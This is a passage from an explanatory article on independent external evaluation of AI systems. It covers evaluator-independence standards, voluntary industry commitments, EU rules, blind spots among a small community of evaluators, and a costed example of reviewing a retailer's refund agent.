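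Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 concerns control by the company under test, so a donor who owns shares in that company could fund the evaluator without breaching that section. The general condition on conflicts of interest might require disclosure if the evaluator knows about the shares and considers them relevant. Asking each major donor to declare holdings in AI companies would be a modest addition. It would matter most for non-profits that refuse company money, because they must raise their funds elsewhere.

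The objections make AEF-1 a weaker guarantee of independence than its title suggests, but it keeps much of its practical value. NPR could report that SecureBio had four days because SecureBio had published that information. A completed checklist also helps a buyer decide what else to ask.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that President Trump presented after meeting industry leaders. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and NPR found no common standards for how evaluators and companies work together.

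An assessment of safety practices may also differ from a test of a product. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews every agent before release, yet never run one of the agents or ask who wrote the success criteria.

The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require independent assessments in certain situations. These accounts are compatible because the code is voluntary. Its requirements apply to companies that sign it, which they do to show that they comply with the Act.

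The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice, leaving the two sides to negotiate much of it. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. The workshop concerned models that pose systemic risks, so a company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model would not look there for rules about its own tests.

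Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such laws would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### What outsiders miss

At first, an independent evaluator lacks the builders' knowledge of the system, such as how the payment tool behaves when a connection drops. The engineers can explain this without sharing their own list of failures.

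Outsiders also bring assumptions from their own field. Several of the African projects translated or adapted tests from English, and Adan and colleagues warn that this can import ideas about harm and good performance that don't fit where people use the system. Likewise, a specialist in biological weapons or cyberattacks may be excellent at that work but never think to check everyday questions, such as who should get the money for a returned scarf.

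The field is small, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

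By the earlier arithmetic, a second evaluator from the same circle may add little, even if both are honest. The Forum's signatories ask companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. For the shop, a returns clerk and a payments specialist would probably make a better pair than two AI testing firms.

### Terms for the refund agent

Few companies need embedded evaluators to check a refund agent with a $100 limit. If a shop sells its agent to another business, the buyer's own staff may be enough to check it.

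Suppose a chain of bookshops is considering the agent. Its returns clerk picks 30 old tickets at random, writes down what should have happened in each, and sends the customers' messages to a trial copy of the agent. Each task takes 15 minutes to prepare and each transcript takes 11 minutes to read, so the work takes 13 hours and costs $1,300 at $100 an hour. If one ticket in ten involves a gift, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a situation that arises in one ticket in 50, the chance is about 45%, so the clerk should add any rare but expensive cases that colleagues remember.

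The clerk is independent of the shop in almost every way that matters, because the chain pays for the work, sets the criteria, can repeat the test whenever it likes, and can refuse to buy. The main weakness is that the clerk can't see whether refunds reach a bank unless the shop provides payment records from the trial.

If the shop has no such customer, it can pay for a small review. A returns specialist could spend 13 hours writing 30 tasks and reading the 30 transcripts, then three hours writing a report. The 16 hours would cost $1,600.

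| Term | Agreement between the shop and the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Harms, tasks and scoring | The reviewer writes all three from the refund policy and old tickets, before seeing the shop's tests |
| Access | The version going on sale, through the customer chat, with payment records for a week afterwards |
| Payment | A fixed fee, half of it in advance, and no other business with the shop |
| Publication | The shop may remove customers' details and security information; buyers may see the rest, including failures |
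| Repetition | The reviewer may test again with new tasks after any major change, at a price agreed now |
| Bad result | Any refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong person holds the release; the engineers answer every other finding within ten days |

Whether the review is worth its $1,600 fee depends on who has already looked. In the earlier example, the expected loss after the builders' own review was $30,000. An outsider who found two thirds of such gaps would reduce that loss by $20,000. If the shop's support worker had already caught 91% of them, the remaining expected loss would be $2,700, and the same outsider would reduce it by $1,800, only $200 more than the fee.
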